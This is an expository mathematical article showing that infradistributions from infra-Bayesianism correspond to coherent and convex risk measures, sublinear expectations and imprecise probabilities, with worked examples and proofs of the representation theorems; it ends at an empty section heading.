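# Infradistributions, coherent risk measures and sublinear expectations

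## What are infradistributions, risk measures and sublinear expectations?

An infradistribution represents the beliefs of an agent that cannot commit to a single probability distribution. It assigns each payoff function (a bounded function that gives the gain in each possible outcome) the lowest value that the function gets over a set of evaluators. In the simplest case, the evaluators are ordinary probability distributions. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infradistributions in 2020 as the basic object of infra-Bayesianism, a theory of belief and decision that grew out of research on AI alignment.

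By then mathematicians had spent about two decades studying almost identical functionals. Coherent and convex risk measures, studied in mathematical finance since the late 1990s, give the capital a bank has to hold against an uncertain position. Sublinear expectations, from probability theory, replace the usual single expected value with the largest expected value over a set of distributions. The fields differ more in vocabulary than in content, and much of the translation takes only a line or two of algebra.

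### A bet with uncertain odds

Suppose a bet pays 10 if some event happens and loses 5 if it doesn't, and the bettor knows only that the event's probability p lies between 0.3 and 0.45. Kosoy used this interval to explain the basic idea in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP. The expected payoff is 10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5, which ranges from −0.5 at p = 0.3 to 1.75 at p = 0.45. Someone who values a bet by its worst expected payoff values this one at −0.5 and turns it down. The other side of the bet has expected payoff 5 − 15p, which is −1.75 at worst, so they turn that down too. No single value of p explains both refusals, because for any given p the two expected payoffs add up to zero and so can't both be negative.

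We can think of a probability distribution as a map from payoffs to numbers. With two outcomes, a payoff f is a pair (x, y), and a distribution μ that gives the first outcome probability p sends f to μ(f) = px + (1 − p)y. This map is linear, it increases when the payoff increases, and it sends the constant payoff 1 to 1. Conversely, any map with those properties comes from a probability distribution (infinite spaces also require a continuity condition). Kosoy told AXRP that one can regard distributions as just a way to take expected values, and that infra-Bayesianism begins by replacing these linear maps with increasing concave ones.

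The cautious bettor already has such a functional. Write h for the lower expectation, the smallest value a payoff gets over the set. In the example,

h(x, y) = min(0.3x + 0.7y, 0.45x + 0.55y).

A minimum of linear maps is concave, so a mixture of two payoffs is worth at least the average of their separate values. For example, half of each side of the bet pays zero for certain and is worth zero, while the average of −0.5 and −1.75 is −1.125. The mixture is worth more because the two halves hedge each other. A linear functional can't reflect this, because it always values a mixture at exactly the average.

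Peng (2010), in *Nonlinear Expectations and Stochastic Calculus under Uncertainty*, gives a technical reason to work with payoffs rather than only a lower and upper probability for each event: the probabilities of events generally lose part of the information. An example from his book shows this, though the calculation below is not in it. A box holds 100 white, black and yellow balls. The owner reveals only that there are as many white balls as black ones, and between 20 and 25 of each. A white ball pays 1, a black ball loses 1, and a yellow ball pays nothing. Since white and black are equally likely under every admissible distribution, the expected value of this payoff is exactly 0. The range of probabilities for each event leaves out the fact that the numbers of white and black balls are equal. A box with 25 white, 20 black and 55 yellow balls therefore fits every one of those ranges, but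 the same payoff then has expected value 0.05.

### Bank capital and the coherent axioms

A bank supervisor faces the same problem as the bettor, and first decides which positions are acceptable. The risk measure ρ(f) is then the smallest amount of cash the bank must add to the position f to make it acceptable.

Value at Risk, the industry's standard rule, accepts a position if the probability of a loss stays below some threshold, say 5 per cent. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, show that this rule can penalise diversification and doesn't account for the size of rare losses. Suppose two loans each lose 1 with probability 4 per cent, but never both at once. Either loan alone requires no capital, but a bank that holds both loses 1 with probability 8 per cent and must put up 1. A 4 per cent chance of losing a million also requires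 no capital, just like a 4 per cent chance of losing 1.

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties and gave the name "coherent" to the measures that have them all. For payoffs f and g, any constant c and any a ≥ 0:

1. Monotonicity: if f is at least as good as g in every outcome, then ρ(f) ≤ ρ(g).
2. Cash invariance: ρ(f + c) = ρ(f) − c.
3. Subadditivity: ρ(f + g) ≤ ρ(f) + ρ(g).
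4. Positive homogeneity: ρ(af) = aρ(f).

The third property excludes Value at Risk. The fourth, positive homogeneity, is the disputed one. It implies that if a position is acceptable, so are a million copies of it, which Föllmer and Weber consider questionable from a financial point of view. They give two further reasons to drop it. Limits on how much of an asset a bank may trade can turn a coherent measure into one that is not positively homogeneous. And if a supervisor accepts positions by their expected utility, with a strictly concave utility function, the resulting risk measure is not coherent.

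Between 2000 and 2002 three sets of researchers (Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin, Heath, and Föllmer and Schied) independently proposed the weaker notion of a convex risk measure. It keeps monotonicity and cash invariance, and in place of the other two it has convexity:

ρ(af + (1 − a)g) ≤ aρ(f) + (1 − a)ρ(g) for a between 0 and 1.

Convexity and positive homogeneity together give back subadditivity, so a coherent risk measure is exactly a convex one that scales.

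### Sublinear expectations, and the signs

Peng came to these functionals from a different problem. A trader who sells an option wants enough money to cover the obligation under every model the trader takes seriously, but may know only an interval for the volatility of the underlying price. The trader then has no single distribution of price paths to average over. Peng built a counterpart of Brownian motion and a stochastic calculus for this situation, and he names uncertainty in statistics, measures of risk and this kind of hedging as his main motives.

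Peng starts with a functional Ê that is monotone, subadditive and positively homogeneous, and that preserves constants (Ê(c) = c). Subadditivity and the preservation of constants together imply cash invariance, Ê(f + c) = Ê(f) + c. Subadditivity gives Ê(f + c) ≤ Ê(f) + Ê(c) = Ê(f) + c, and applying it to f = (f + c) − c gives the reverse inequality, Ê(f) ≤ Ê(f + c) − c.

The match with finance therefore needs no detective work. Peng states it himself: if Ê is a sublinear expectation, then ρ(f) = Ê(−f) is a coherent risk measure, and the same formula read backwards turns a coherent risk measure into a sublinear expectation. The lower expectation h fits in with two changes of sign:

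ρ(f) = −h(f) and Ê(f) = −h(−f).

Substituting these into the axioms gives the last column below.

| | Risk measure ρ | Sublinear expectation Ê | Lower expectation h |
|---|---|---|---|
| f ≥ g everywhere | ρ(f) ≤ ρ(g) | Ê(f) ≥ Ê(g) | h(f) ≥ h(g) |
| sure amount c | ρ(f + c) = ρ(f) − c | Ê(f + c) = Ê(f) + c | h(f + c) = h(f) + c |
| sum of two payoffs | ρ(f + g) ≤ ρ(f) + ρ(g) | Ê(f + g) ≤ Ê(f) + Ê(g) | h(f + g) ≥ h(f) + h(g) |
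| multiple a ≥ 0 | ρ(af) = aρ(f) | Ê(af) = aÊ(f) | h(af) = ah(f) |

For the bet at 10 against 5, h(f) = −0.5, so ρ(f) = 0.5. Adding 0.5 in cash makes the bet pay 10.5 or −4.5, which averages zero at p = 0.3. The other side of the bet had h(−f) = −1.75, so Ê(f) = 1.75, the top of the range. Ê(−f), the largest value of 5 − 15p, is 0.5, which equals ρ(f), as in Peng's formula.

Readers who move between these literatures can confuse which expectation is the pessimistic one. It is the upper expectation when the variable stands for a loss, as it often does in Peng's work, and h when the variable stands for a gain.

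### Infradistributions

Kosoy wants such an object to deal with non-realizability, a problem unrelated to markets, and in the AXRP interview she gives this as the purpose of infra-Bayesianism. The usual guarantees that a Bayesian agent will learn the truth assume that one of its hypotheses is true. This assumption fails for an agent inside the world, because the world contains the agent itself, and perhaps other agents that are more complex, so no hypothesis the agent can compute describes all of it.

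The agent may still get some feature of the world right. For example, in an endless sequence of bits, every even-numbered bit might be 0 while the odd-numbered ones follow no computable rule. The hypothesis "the even bits are 0" corresponds to the set of all distributions that give this probability one, which fixes the even bits and leaves the odd ones unconstrained. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, asked why a Bayesian could not simply average over such a set. Kosoy answered that the average is again one distribution, which makes definite predictions about the odd bits too. Any distribution the agent can work with is also computationally simple, so an ordinary Bayesian is in effect certain that the world is simple.

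A closed convex set of probability distributions is a credal set, and its lower expectation has every property in the last column of the table. Infradistributions are more general than that. Appel and Kosoy first defined them over compact metric spaces and then, still in 2020, over Polish spaces. These are the spaces that have a countable dense subset and admit a metric in which every sequence that ought to converge does so. The natural numbers and the real line are both examples. In functional form, an infradistribution is a map h from bounded continuous payoff functions to real numbers with five properties:

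1. It is monotone.
2. It is concave.
3. It has h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1.
4. It is Lipschitz: for some constant L, two payoffs that never differ by more than d have values that differ by at most Ld.
5. It has compact almost-support: for every ε > 0 there is a compact set of outcomes such that, if two payoffs agree on that set and differ by at most d elsewhere, their values differ by at most εd.

The last condition is a cousin of the fact that a probability distribution on the real line has to tail off in both directions.

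The definition of an infradistribution includes monotonicity, but it requires only the sure amounts 0 and 1 to be valued at 0 and 1. None of its five conditions requires a sure gain of 2 to be worth 2. Concavity replaces the table's conditions on sums and multiples.

The set form says what the evaluators are. An a-measure is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ ≥ 0 scales it, and b ≥ 0 is a constant. It values a payoff f at λμ(f) + b. An infradistribution is then a set H of a-measures with these properties:

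1. H is convex.
2. H is closed.
3. H is upper-complete: if an a-measure belongs to H, so does the same one with a larger constant b.
4. The measures λμ in H all lie in one compact set of measures.
5. Some a-measure in H has b = 0, some a-measure has λ + b = 1, and none has λ + b below 1.

The value of a payoff f is the lowest value that the a-measures in H give it, h(f) = inf(λμ(f) + b) over H. The fifth condition is normalisation stated for sets, since an a-measure values the constant payoff 0 at b and the constant payoff 1 at λ + b. Upper-completeness changes no values, because raising b never lowers the minimum, but it ensures that two different sets never define the same h. Appel and Kosoy prove that H and h determine each other. The a-measures that matter are the minimal points, whose b cannot be lowered without leaving H. If all the minimal points have λ = 1 and b = 0, the infradistribution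 is a credal set, and Appel and Kosoy call it crisp.

The reason for attaching a scale and a constant to a distribution is what happens when the agent learns something. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, the opening post of the 2020 sequence by Diffractor (Appel's pseudonym) and Vanessa, has a good example. The post now carries a notice that its notation is obsolete and recommends Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* as an introduction, but the example doesn't depend on the notation.

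An agent sees the result of a fair coin flip, then says "heads" or "tails". It is in one of two environments and has no probabilities for which one. In COPY, it gets 1 for naming the side that shows and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, if the coin shows heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads", and if the coin shows tails, it gets 0.5 whatever it says.

Saying "tails" on tails helps in one environment and does no harm in the other. On heads, the best plan in advance is to say "tails" as well. Always saying "tails" is worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so 0.5 at worst, while naming the side that shows is worth 1 in COPY but only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Suppose the coin then lands heads and the agent forgets everything about the tails branch. Either answer is now worth 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the worst cases tie and the agent no longer has any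 reason to follow its plan.

A-measures keep the missing information. In both environments the scale λ is 0.5, the probability of heads before the toss. The constant b is the tails branch's contribution to expected reward, which is 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "heads" is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "tails" is worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst cases are 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", the same as before the toss, so the agent sticks to its plan. Kosoy told AXRP that the constant keeps track of expected utility in the branches that did not happen, and the scale keeps track of how likely the present branch was.

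These a-measures do not satisfy the fifth condition, since the smallest constant is 0.25 and the smallest λ + b is 0.75. Subtracting 0.25 from both constants and then doubling the scales and constants fixes this. Both scales become 1, and the constants become 0.5 for COPY and 0 for REVERSE HEADS. The worst cases for "heads" and "tails" become 0 and 0.5, so their order is unchanged.

### What Kosoy and Appel claim as new

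Peng notes that his sublinear expectation is the same as the upper expectation in Huber's robust statistics (1981) and the upper prevision in Walley's theory of imprecise probabilities (1991). He credits Huber with the first proof, for finitely many outcomes, that every sublinear expectation is a maximum over a set of linear expectations, and says that Artzner and colleagues later found the theorem independently.

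Appel and Kosoy also rediscovered these ideas. In the part of the 2020 sequence that develops the mathematics, they write that they learned of imprecise probability and Peng's book only after arriving at the ideas on their own. They call their first three theorems fairly elementary and expect that somebody has proved them in more generality in convex analysis. Later that year they stated that Peng's functionals and Walley's lower previsions correspond to crisp infradistributions. The rediscovery was perhaps not fully independent. Kosoy told AXRP that she had not invented the approach from scratch, and that when she had the idea she had probably heard vaguely of imprecise probability but not read much about it.

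They do claim as new the extra data in a-measures, the update rule that this data makes possible, and the treatment of environments that connects all this with reinforcement learning. The update rule keeps the agent to its earlier plan, as in the coin example. In the interview, Kosoy called the connection with reinforcement learning the main novelty.

The connection with reinforcement learning could be new even if economists or financial mathematicians already had everything else in this claim. An obvious candidate for a precedent for the extra data is the convex risk measure, which Föllmer and Weber write as a worst case over distributions, with each distribution's expected loss reduced by its own penalty. Reversing the sign turns expected loss minus a penalty into expected payoff plus a constant, which is the value of an a-measure with λ = 1. After rescaling, the coin example has this form,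 with a penalty of 0.5 on COPY and none on REVERSE HEADS. Their formula has no counterpart to a scale λ different from 1.

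## Why is a coherent risk measure the same thing as a set of probability distributions?

The four coherence axioms restrict only how the required capital may change when a position improves, receives cash, grows in size or is combined with another position. None of them involves probability, yet a rule satisfies all four exactly when the capital it requires is the worst expected loss over some set of probability distributions.

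Here is the theorem for the lower expectation h when there are finitely many outcomes. A functional h is monotone, cash-additive, positively homogeneous and superadditive (a sum of payoffs is worth at least the sum of their values) if and only if there is a closed convex set C of probability distributions such that, for every payoff f,

h(f) = min μ(f) over all μ in C.

Only one closed convex set C represents a given h in this way. In finance, the members of C are scenarios. *Closedness of convex sets in Orlicz spaces with applications to dual representation* (2016) compares them to stress tests, where the risk of a position is its worst expected loss over all the tests.

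One half of the theorem, from the set to the axioms, is easy to check. Each expected value μ(f) rises when f rises, gains c when f gains c, and scales with f. The minimum over C keeps these properties. It is also superadditive, because the minimum of μ(f) + μ(g) uses the same μ for both payoffs, so it can't be lower than the sum of the separate minimums, which can use a different μ for each. The other half, from the axioms to the set, needs a proof, which is easier to follow after an example.

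### Average value at risk

Average value at risk, or expected shortfall, is a coherent alternative to Value at Risk. At level 0.8, it averages the payoff over the worst 80 per cent of outcomes. Suppose a fair coin pays 0 on tails and 1 on heads. Tails accounts for 50 of those 80 percentage points and heads for the other 30, so the average is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. This is the lower expectation, and the risk measure is ρ(f) = −0.375, so the holder could take out 0.375 in cash and still have an acceptable position.

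If the coin pays x on tails and y on heads, the same calculation gives

h(x, y) = 0.625 min(x, y) + 0.375 max(x, y).

Average value at risk at level 0.8 starts from a single distribution, here the fair coin. Its set C contains every distribution with density at most 1.25, meaning that no outcome gets more than 1.25 times its original probability. The distribution in C with the lowest expected payoff has as much probability as possible on the worst outcomes. Its probabilities are therefore 1.25 times the original ones over the worst 80 per cent, where they add up to 1 because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, and zero over the rest. Averaging over the worst 80 per cent uses these same probabilities, so it gives the lowest expected payoff in C.

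For the coin, neither side can then have probability above 0.625, so the probability of heads lies between 0.375 and 0.625. The lowest expected value of a payoff of 1 on heads is 0.375, as before.

At level α, the bound on the density is 1/α. At level 1, the bound is 1, which leaves only the fair coin. At any level of 0.5 or less, the bound is at least 2, so every distribution on the coin satisfies it and h(x, y) = min(x, y).

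Average value at risk also works better than Value at Risk for the two loans, each of which loses 1 with probability 4 per cent, but never at the same time as the other. In the worst 5 per cent of outcomes for a single loan, 4 percentage points have a loss of 1 and the remaining point has no loss, so the loan requires capital of 0.8. A bank with both loans needs 1, less than the 1.6 it would need for the two separately. A loan that could lose a million instead of 1 would require 800,000.

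### Acceptance sets

The set of acceptable positions gives another picture of C. Peng calls a set of positions a coherent acceptance set if it has four properties. First, any position at least as good as an acceptable one is acceptable. Second, doing nothing is acceptable and a sure loss of 1 is not. Third, positive multiples of acceptable positions are acceptable. Fourth, mixtures of two acceptable positions are acceptable. Such a set is a convex cone that contains every position without losses.

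Delbaen (2022), in *Monetary Utility Functions on C_b(X) Spaces*, works with the lower expectation under the name "coherent utility function" and recovers it from the acceptance set A:

h(f) = the largest m for which f − m is in A.

In words, h(f) is the highest price a bank can pay for f and still hold an acceptable position.

For average value at risk on the coin, A contains every payoff (x, y) without losses, and every payoff with a loss on one side and a gain at least 5/3 as large on the other. The two bets that lose 3 on one side and win 5 on the other therefore lie on the edges of the cone. A bank that pays m for the bet on heads holds (−m, 1 − m), which is acceptable if 1 − m is at least 5m/3. The highest acceptable price is therefore 0.375.

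The distributions in C are exactly those that give every acceptable position an expected value of at least zero. If the probability of heads is p, the bet (−3, 5) has expected value 8p − 3, which is non-negative when p ≥ 0.375. The bet (5, −3) has expected value 5 − 8p, which is non-negative when p ≤ 0.625. So each edge of the cone gives one end of the interval. A stricter supervisor accepts fewer positions, so the distributions have fewer conditions to meet and C is larger.

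### The proof for finitely many outcomes

Peng's lecture notes *G-Brownian Motion and Dynamic Risk Measure under Volatility Uncertainty* (2007) prove the representation by separating convex sets. The proof below does the same for the lower expectation on n outcomes and is arranged to show what each axiom contributes.

A payoff f is a list of n numbers. Superadditivity and homogeneity make h concave, so the region on and below its graph is convex. Take any payoff f₀. By the separating hyperplane theorem, some flat surface touches this region at the point above f₀ and has the whole region on one side. The surface can't be vertical, because h has a finite value at every payoff around f₀. It is therefore the graph of a function w·f + b, where w·f = w₁f₁ + … + wₙfₙ for some weights w₁, …, wₙ and b is a constant. Hence

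w·f + b ≥ h(f) for every f, with equality at f₀.

So far the weights could be negative, their total could be anything, and there is an unwanted constant b. The remaining steps deal with these.

Monotonicity makes the weights non-negative. If some wᵢ were negative, raising the payoff f₀ by 1 in outcome i alone would lower w·f + b below h(f₀). Since h can't fall, it would then exceed w·f + b, contradicting the inequality. The other three axioms don't rule out negative weights, since the functional 1.2x − 0.2y satisfies them but puts a negative weight on y.

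Cash-additivity makes the weights add up to 1. Let W be their total and add a sure amount c to f₀. The left side of the inequality changes by cW and the right side by c, so cW ≥ c. With c = 1 this gives W ≥ 1, and with c = −1 it gives W ≤ 1.

Homogeneity forces the constant b to be zero. At f = 0 the inequality gives b ≥ h(0) = 0. At f = 2f₀ the left side is 2w·f₀ + b = 2h(f₀) − b and the right side is h(2f₀) = 2h(f₀), so b ≤ 0.

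The weights w are now a probability distribution. The expected value of f under w is at least h(f) for every payoff f, with equality at f₀. Let C be the set of all distributions μ with μ(f) ≥ h(f) for every payoff f. The construction works for any f₀, so for each f some μ in C has μ(f) = h(f), and h(f) is therefore the minimum of μ(f) over C. The set C is closed and convex because linear inequalities define it.

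Finally, two different closed convex sets can't define the same h. One of them must contain a distribution μ that lies outside the other. A hyperplane separates μ from the other set, so some payoff f has a lower expected value under μ than under every distribution in the other set. The two lower expectations therefore differ at f.

In the coin example, the surface that touches the graph at (0, 1) has weights 0.625 on tails and 0.375 on heads. At (1, 0) the weights are swapped. The graph has a ridge along the constant payoffs, where every distribution in C gives a touching surface.

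The proof also shows why an a-measure has the form λμ(f) + b. An infradistribution h is concave and monotone, so the construction still gives touching surfaces with non-negative weights and a constant b. The total weight λ can differ from 1 because h need not be cash-additive. The constant b can be positive because h need not be homogeneous, but it cannot be negative, since the step that showed b ≥ 0 used only h(0) = 0, which every infradistribution satisfies.

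Peng's 2010 book handles infinitely many outcomes with the Hahn–Banach theorem, which extends a linear functional from a small space to a larger one. For a payoff f, he defines a functional on the multiples of f by sending af to aÊ(f), then extends it to a linear functional on all payoffs that never exceeds Ê. The subadditivity and homogeneity of Ê are enough for this extension to exist. Because Ê is also monotone and preserves constants, the extension is an expectation. Its probabilities need not be countably additive unless Ê also satisfies a continuity condition.

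### A theorem with many discoverers

Peter Huber's robust statistics deals with data that come from a distribution near the one the statistician assumed. A standard way to define "near" is to mix the assumed distribution with a share ε of any other distribution. For a fair coin and ε = 0.25, the probability of heads then lies between 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 and 0.375 + 0.25 = 0.625. Average value at risk at level 0.8 gives the same set for the coin, but the two rules usually differ. With three equally likely outcomes, Huber's mixture can raise the probability of one outcome to 0.5, while the density bound for average value at risk allows only about 0.417.

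In the 2007 notes, Peng credited Artzner and colleagues with systematically introducing these functionals for finitely many outcomes, and Delbaen with the general case. He mentioned Huber's work as an even earlier study but did not yet credit Huber with the first proof.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler arrived at the same functional from economics in 1989. They started from a person's preferences among uncertain prospects and made two main changes to the usual axioms. Under certainty independence, mixing two prospects with the same sure amount, in the same proportion, doesn't change which one the person prefers. Under uncertainty aversion, a mixture of two equally good prospects is at least as good as either. A person whose preferences satisfy these two axioms and some standard ones acts as if they had a utility function and a set of distributions, and chose the prospect with the highest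 worst-case expected utility over that set. Economists call this maxmin expected utility.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms look different from those for bank capital, but a short calculation connects them. Measure payoffs in units of utility and let h(f) be the sure amount that the person finds as good as f. Certainty independence then gives

h(af + (1 − a)c) = ah(f) + (1 − a)c for a between 0 and 1.

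Setting c = 0 gives positive homogeneity. Setting a = 1/2 and doubling both sides then gives cash-additivity, so a single axiom about preferences implies two axioms about capital. Uncertainty aversion gives concavity. *Risk measures and robust optimization problems*, a set of lecture notes from the mid-2000s, also notes the close connection between coherent or convex risk measures and preferences under Knightian uncertainty, where a person has no single probability distribution to rely on.

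In Peter Walley's 1991 theory of imprecise probabilities, a person's lower prevision for a gamble is the highest price they are willing to pay for it. The acceptance set gave h(f) above in the same way. Bickis's *The Geometry of Imprecise Inference* summarises Walley's lower envelope theorem: lower previsions that satisfy the coherence axioms are the lowest expected values over a set of probability distributions. Isaac Levi called such a set a "credal set". According to Bickis, Walley's new idea was that a person could state bounds on expected values, and for only some gambles.

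Suppose someone will pay up to 0.375 for a ticket that pays 1 if a coin lands heads, and up to 0.375 for one that pays 1 if it lands tails, and has stated no other prices. These prices are consistent with any distribution that gives heads a probability between 0.375 and 0.625. The price of any other gamble on the coin is its lowest expected value under these distributions. For a bet that wins 5 on heads and loses 3 on tails, this price is zero.

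Artzner and colleagues reached the theorem through the rules that exchanges and regulators use to set capital. In the abstract of their 1999 paper, they say they demonstrate the "universality of scenario-based methods" for providing coherent measures. This is the theorem in financial terms, since a supervisor can always get a coherent measure from a list of scenarios and can't get one any other way. Delbaen's *Coherent Risk Measures on General Probability Spaces* (2000), a preprint of the paper published in 2002, extended the definition beyond finitely many outcomes and related it to game theory.

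In the general setting, it is convenient to describe each distribution by its density. *Closedness of convex sets in Orlicz spaces* states Delbaen's theorem in terms of a set of densities, which are non-negative random variables with expected value 1. For average value at risk on the coin, the densities in the set are the pairs of numbers between 0.75 and 1.25 whose average is 1.

### Crisp infradistributions

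Appel and Kosoy define an infradistribution as crisp if

h(c + af) = c + ah(f) for every real c and every a ≥ 0.

They prove that this is equivalent to the description by minimal points, which all have λ = 1 and b = 0. The equation closely resembles the one from certainty independence. It lets the agent take a sure amount and a positive scale factor out of the evaluation. Setting a = 1 gives cash-additivity, and setting c = 0 gives homogeneity.

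The other axioms follow because an infradistribution is monotone and concave. Concavity and homogeneity together give h(f + g) = 2h(f/2 + g/2) ≥ h(f) + h(g), which is superadditivity. So every crisp infradistribution is a coherent risk measure with the sign reversed.

Conversely, a coherent lower expectation h on a finite space satisfies every condition for an infradistribution. Monotonicity is an axiom, and concavity follows from superadditivity and homogeneity. Homogeneity gives h(0) = 0, and cash-additivity then gives h(1) = 1. The Lipschitz condition holds with L = 1, because if f and g never differ by more than d, then f ≤ g + d and so h(f) ≤ h(g) + d. The remaining condition, compact almost-support, holds automatically when there are finitely many outcomes, so the two definitions are equivalent on a finite space.

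Appel and Kosoy recognised the match with Peng and Walley, and they describe crispness as the most important and best-behaved property of an infradistribution. They also give a criterion for crispness that assumes less than cash-additivity, namely that the infradistribution is homogeneous and has L = 1. In set form, homogeneity makes b = 0 at every minimal point. Normalisation then requires λ ≥ 1 and the Lipschitz condition requires λ ≤ 1, so λ = 1. The standard definition of a coherent risk measure already assumes cash-additivity, so it doesn't need this criterion.

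On infinite spaces, the closest match to Appel and Kosoy's version is a theorem in a paper by Delbaen from two years later. Like theirs, it covers bounded continuous payoffs on a Polish space. Delbaen recalls that Xinpeng Li asked him for the result in 2014. He needs only a continuity condition weaker than Appel and Kosoy's compact almost-support, and he gets a closed set C, whereas their assumption forces C to be compact.

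For crisp infradistributions, several of Appel and Kosoy's constructions also have older counterparts. The table compares them, with C₁ and C₂ as the credal sets of h₁ and h₂. Appel and Kosoy give the operations and their set forms, though their supremum formula is simplified here for the crisp case. Most of the last column follows from comparing definitions.

| Construction | Lower expectation of f | Credal set | Older counterpart |
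|---|---|---|---|
| Infimum | min(h₁(f), h₂(f)) | closed convex hull of C₁ ∪ C₂ | the higher of two capital requirements |
| Supremum | sup of h₁(f₁) + h₂(f₂) over f₁ + f₂ = f | C₁ ∩ C₂ | the best division of a risk between two parties |
| Mixture | ph₁(f) + (1 − p)h₂(f) | all mixtures pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₂ | a weighted average of two risk measures |
| Pushforward along a map g | h(f(g(x))) | the distributions of g(x) | Peng's distribution of a random variable |
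| Sharp infradistribution | min of f over a compact set K | all distributions on K | the worst-case risk measure |
| Dual | −h(−f) | the same C, with the maximum | Walley's upper prevision, Peng's Ê |

The infimum corresponds to a bank that has to satisfy two supervisors. The bank must hold the larger of the two amounts of capital they require, so its capital must cover the scenarios of both. The convex hull adds mixtures of these scenarios, but this doesn't change the minimum, because the expected value of a mixture lies between the expected values of its parts.

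Appel and Kosoy define the supremum of two infradistributions using a weighted average of two payoffs, pf₁ + (1 − p)f₂, that must not exceed f. For crisp infradistributions, homogeneity lets us absorb the weights into the payoffs, and monotonicity lets us assume the payoffs add up to exactly f. Finding the supremum then means dividing a position f between two parties to maximize the sum of their valuations. Financial mathematicians call this the inf-convolution of two risk measures.

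To see why this gives the intersection, take any distribution μ in both C₁ and C₂. However the parties divide f, h₁(f₁) + h₂(f₂) ≤ μ(f₁) + μ(f₂) = μ(f), so the total can't exceed the lowest expected value of f over the common distributions. On a finite space, another separation argument shows that some division comes as close to this bound as we like.

When C₁ and C₂ have no distribution in common, the supremum doesn't exist as an infradistribution. Suppose one party puts the probability of heads between 0.1 and 0.2, and the other puts it between 0.7 and 0.8. They make a bet in which the first party pays the second t on heads and the second pays the first t on tails. The bet's lowest expected value is 0.6t for the first party and 0.4t for the second. These values add up to t, although the two payoffs always sum to zero, and the parties can make t as large as they like. The formula would therefore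 give the zero payoff an infinite value, which violates the condition h(0) = 0.

Appel and Kosoy also prove that an infinite family of infradistributions has a supremum if every finite part of it has one. For crisp infradistributions, this is the standard topological fact that a family of compact sets has a point in common if every finite part of it does.

The dual turns a lower expectation into the corresponding upper expectation. For the coin that pays 1 on heads, h(−f) = −0.625, so the dual assigns f the value 0.625, the highest expected value over C. Appel and Kosoy take this result from Walley's book. Sharp infradistributions also have a direct match in Peng, who calls a random variable "maximal distributed" if its upper expectation is the maximum of the payoff over a bounded, closed and convex set. He notes that in finance this is called the worst-case risk measure. A sharp infradistribution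 instead takes the minimum over a set K, which need not be convex.

These matches cover only the crisp case, while Appel and Kosoy prove their results for infradistributions in general. For example, two credal sets have a supremum if they share a distribution, but two general infradistributions have one only if their intersection contains an a-measure with b = 0 and an a-measure with λ + b = 1, which may be different. Appel and Kosoy wrote in 2020 that earlier work on imprecise probability didn't seem to have gone beyond crisp infradistributions.

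## What do convex risk measures correspond to?

Under a coherent risk measure, a position ten times as large needs exactly ten times the capital. In a real market it may need more, because a bank that has to sell a large holding quickly can push the price down. *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints* (Föllmer and Schied, 2002) gives this liquidity risk as a reason to replace homogeneity and subadditivity with the weaker condition of convexity.

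A convex risk measure subtracts penalties from expected losses. These penalties are the constants b of an infradistribution whose minimal points all have λ = 1.

### A position that gets riskier with size

Suppose a position gains 1 if a coin lands heads and loses 1 if it lands tails, and a supervisor considers two scenarios. If tails has probability 0.6, the expected loss is 0.2, and the supervisor counts it in full. If tails has probability 0.8, the expected loss is 0.6, but the supervisor finds this scenario less plausible and subtracts 0.4. The capital required for n units of the position is the larger of 0.2n and 0.6n − 0.4. One unit requires 0.2 and ten units require 5.6, which is 28 times as much.

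The example is a special case of one in Pelessoni and Vicig's *Convex Imprecise Previsions for Risk Measurement*, which also shows that some natural-looking rules are not convex risk measures. A convex risk measure with ρ(0) = 0 never requires more capital than the largest possible loss. If capital grew with the square of the position, for example, a position of six units would need 0.2 × 36 = 7.2, although it can't lose more than 6.

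### The representation theorem

With finitely many outcomes, ρ is a convex risk measure if and only if there is a penalty function α such that, for every payoff f,

ρ(f) = sup (μ(−f) − α(μ)) over all probability distributions μ.

Here μ(−f) is the expected loss under μ. The penalty can be infinite, which excludes μ. In the coherent case, every penalty can be taken to be 0 or infinite. Föllmer and Schied submitted their proof in December 2000. Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin (2002), in *Putting order in risk measures*, derived the representation from duality theory.

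For the lower expectation h = −ρ, the theorem becomes

h(f) = inf (μ(f) + α(μ)).

Different penalty functions can give the same h, but one of them is the smallest. If α represents h, then h(f) ≤ μ(f) + α(μ) for every f and μ, so α(μ) ≥ h(f) − μ(f). Since this holds for every payoff, α(μ) can't be lower than

α_min(μ) = sup (h(f) − μ(f)) over all payoffs f.

In terms of the risk measure, this is the supremum of μ(−f) − ρ(f) over all f, or the most by which the linear function f ↦ μ(−f) exceeds ρ. It is the convex conjugate, or Legendre–Fenchel transform, of ρ.

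We still have to show that α_min itself represents h. In the proof for coherent measures, we found, for any payoff f₀, a function w·f + b that is at least h(f) everywhere and equals it at f₀. Monotonicity and cash-additivity made the weights w a probability distribution μ, and homogeneity made b zero. Without homogeneity, b can be positive. Since b is at least h(f) − μ(f) for every f, with equality at f₀, b is α_min(μ). Hence h(f₀) = μ(f₀) + α_min(μ), and since f₀ was arbitrary, α_min represents h. Föllmer and Schied prove the theorem differently, by separating an unacceptable position from the set of acceptable ones.

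They also show that α_min(μ) is the largest expected loss under μ among all acceptable positions. Subtracting h(f) in cash from a payoff f leaves a position that is only just acceptable, and its expected loss under μ is h(f) − μ(f). So if the supervisor accepts positions with large expected losses under μ, μ has a large penalty.

In the example with two scenarios, let q be the probability of tails. The minimal penalty is 2(q − 0.6) for q between 0.6 and 0.8, and infinite elsewhere. At q = 0.7 the penalty is 0.2, although the supervisor never considered that scenario. Adding this scenario doesn't change any capital requirement, because the expected loss minus the penalty at q = 0.7 is the average of its values at 0.6 and 0.8.

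### Legendre–Fenchel duality for infradistributions

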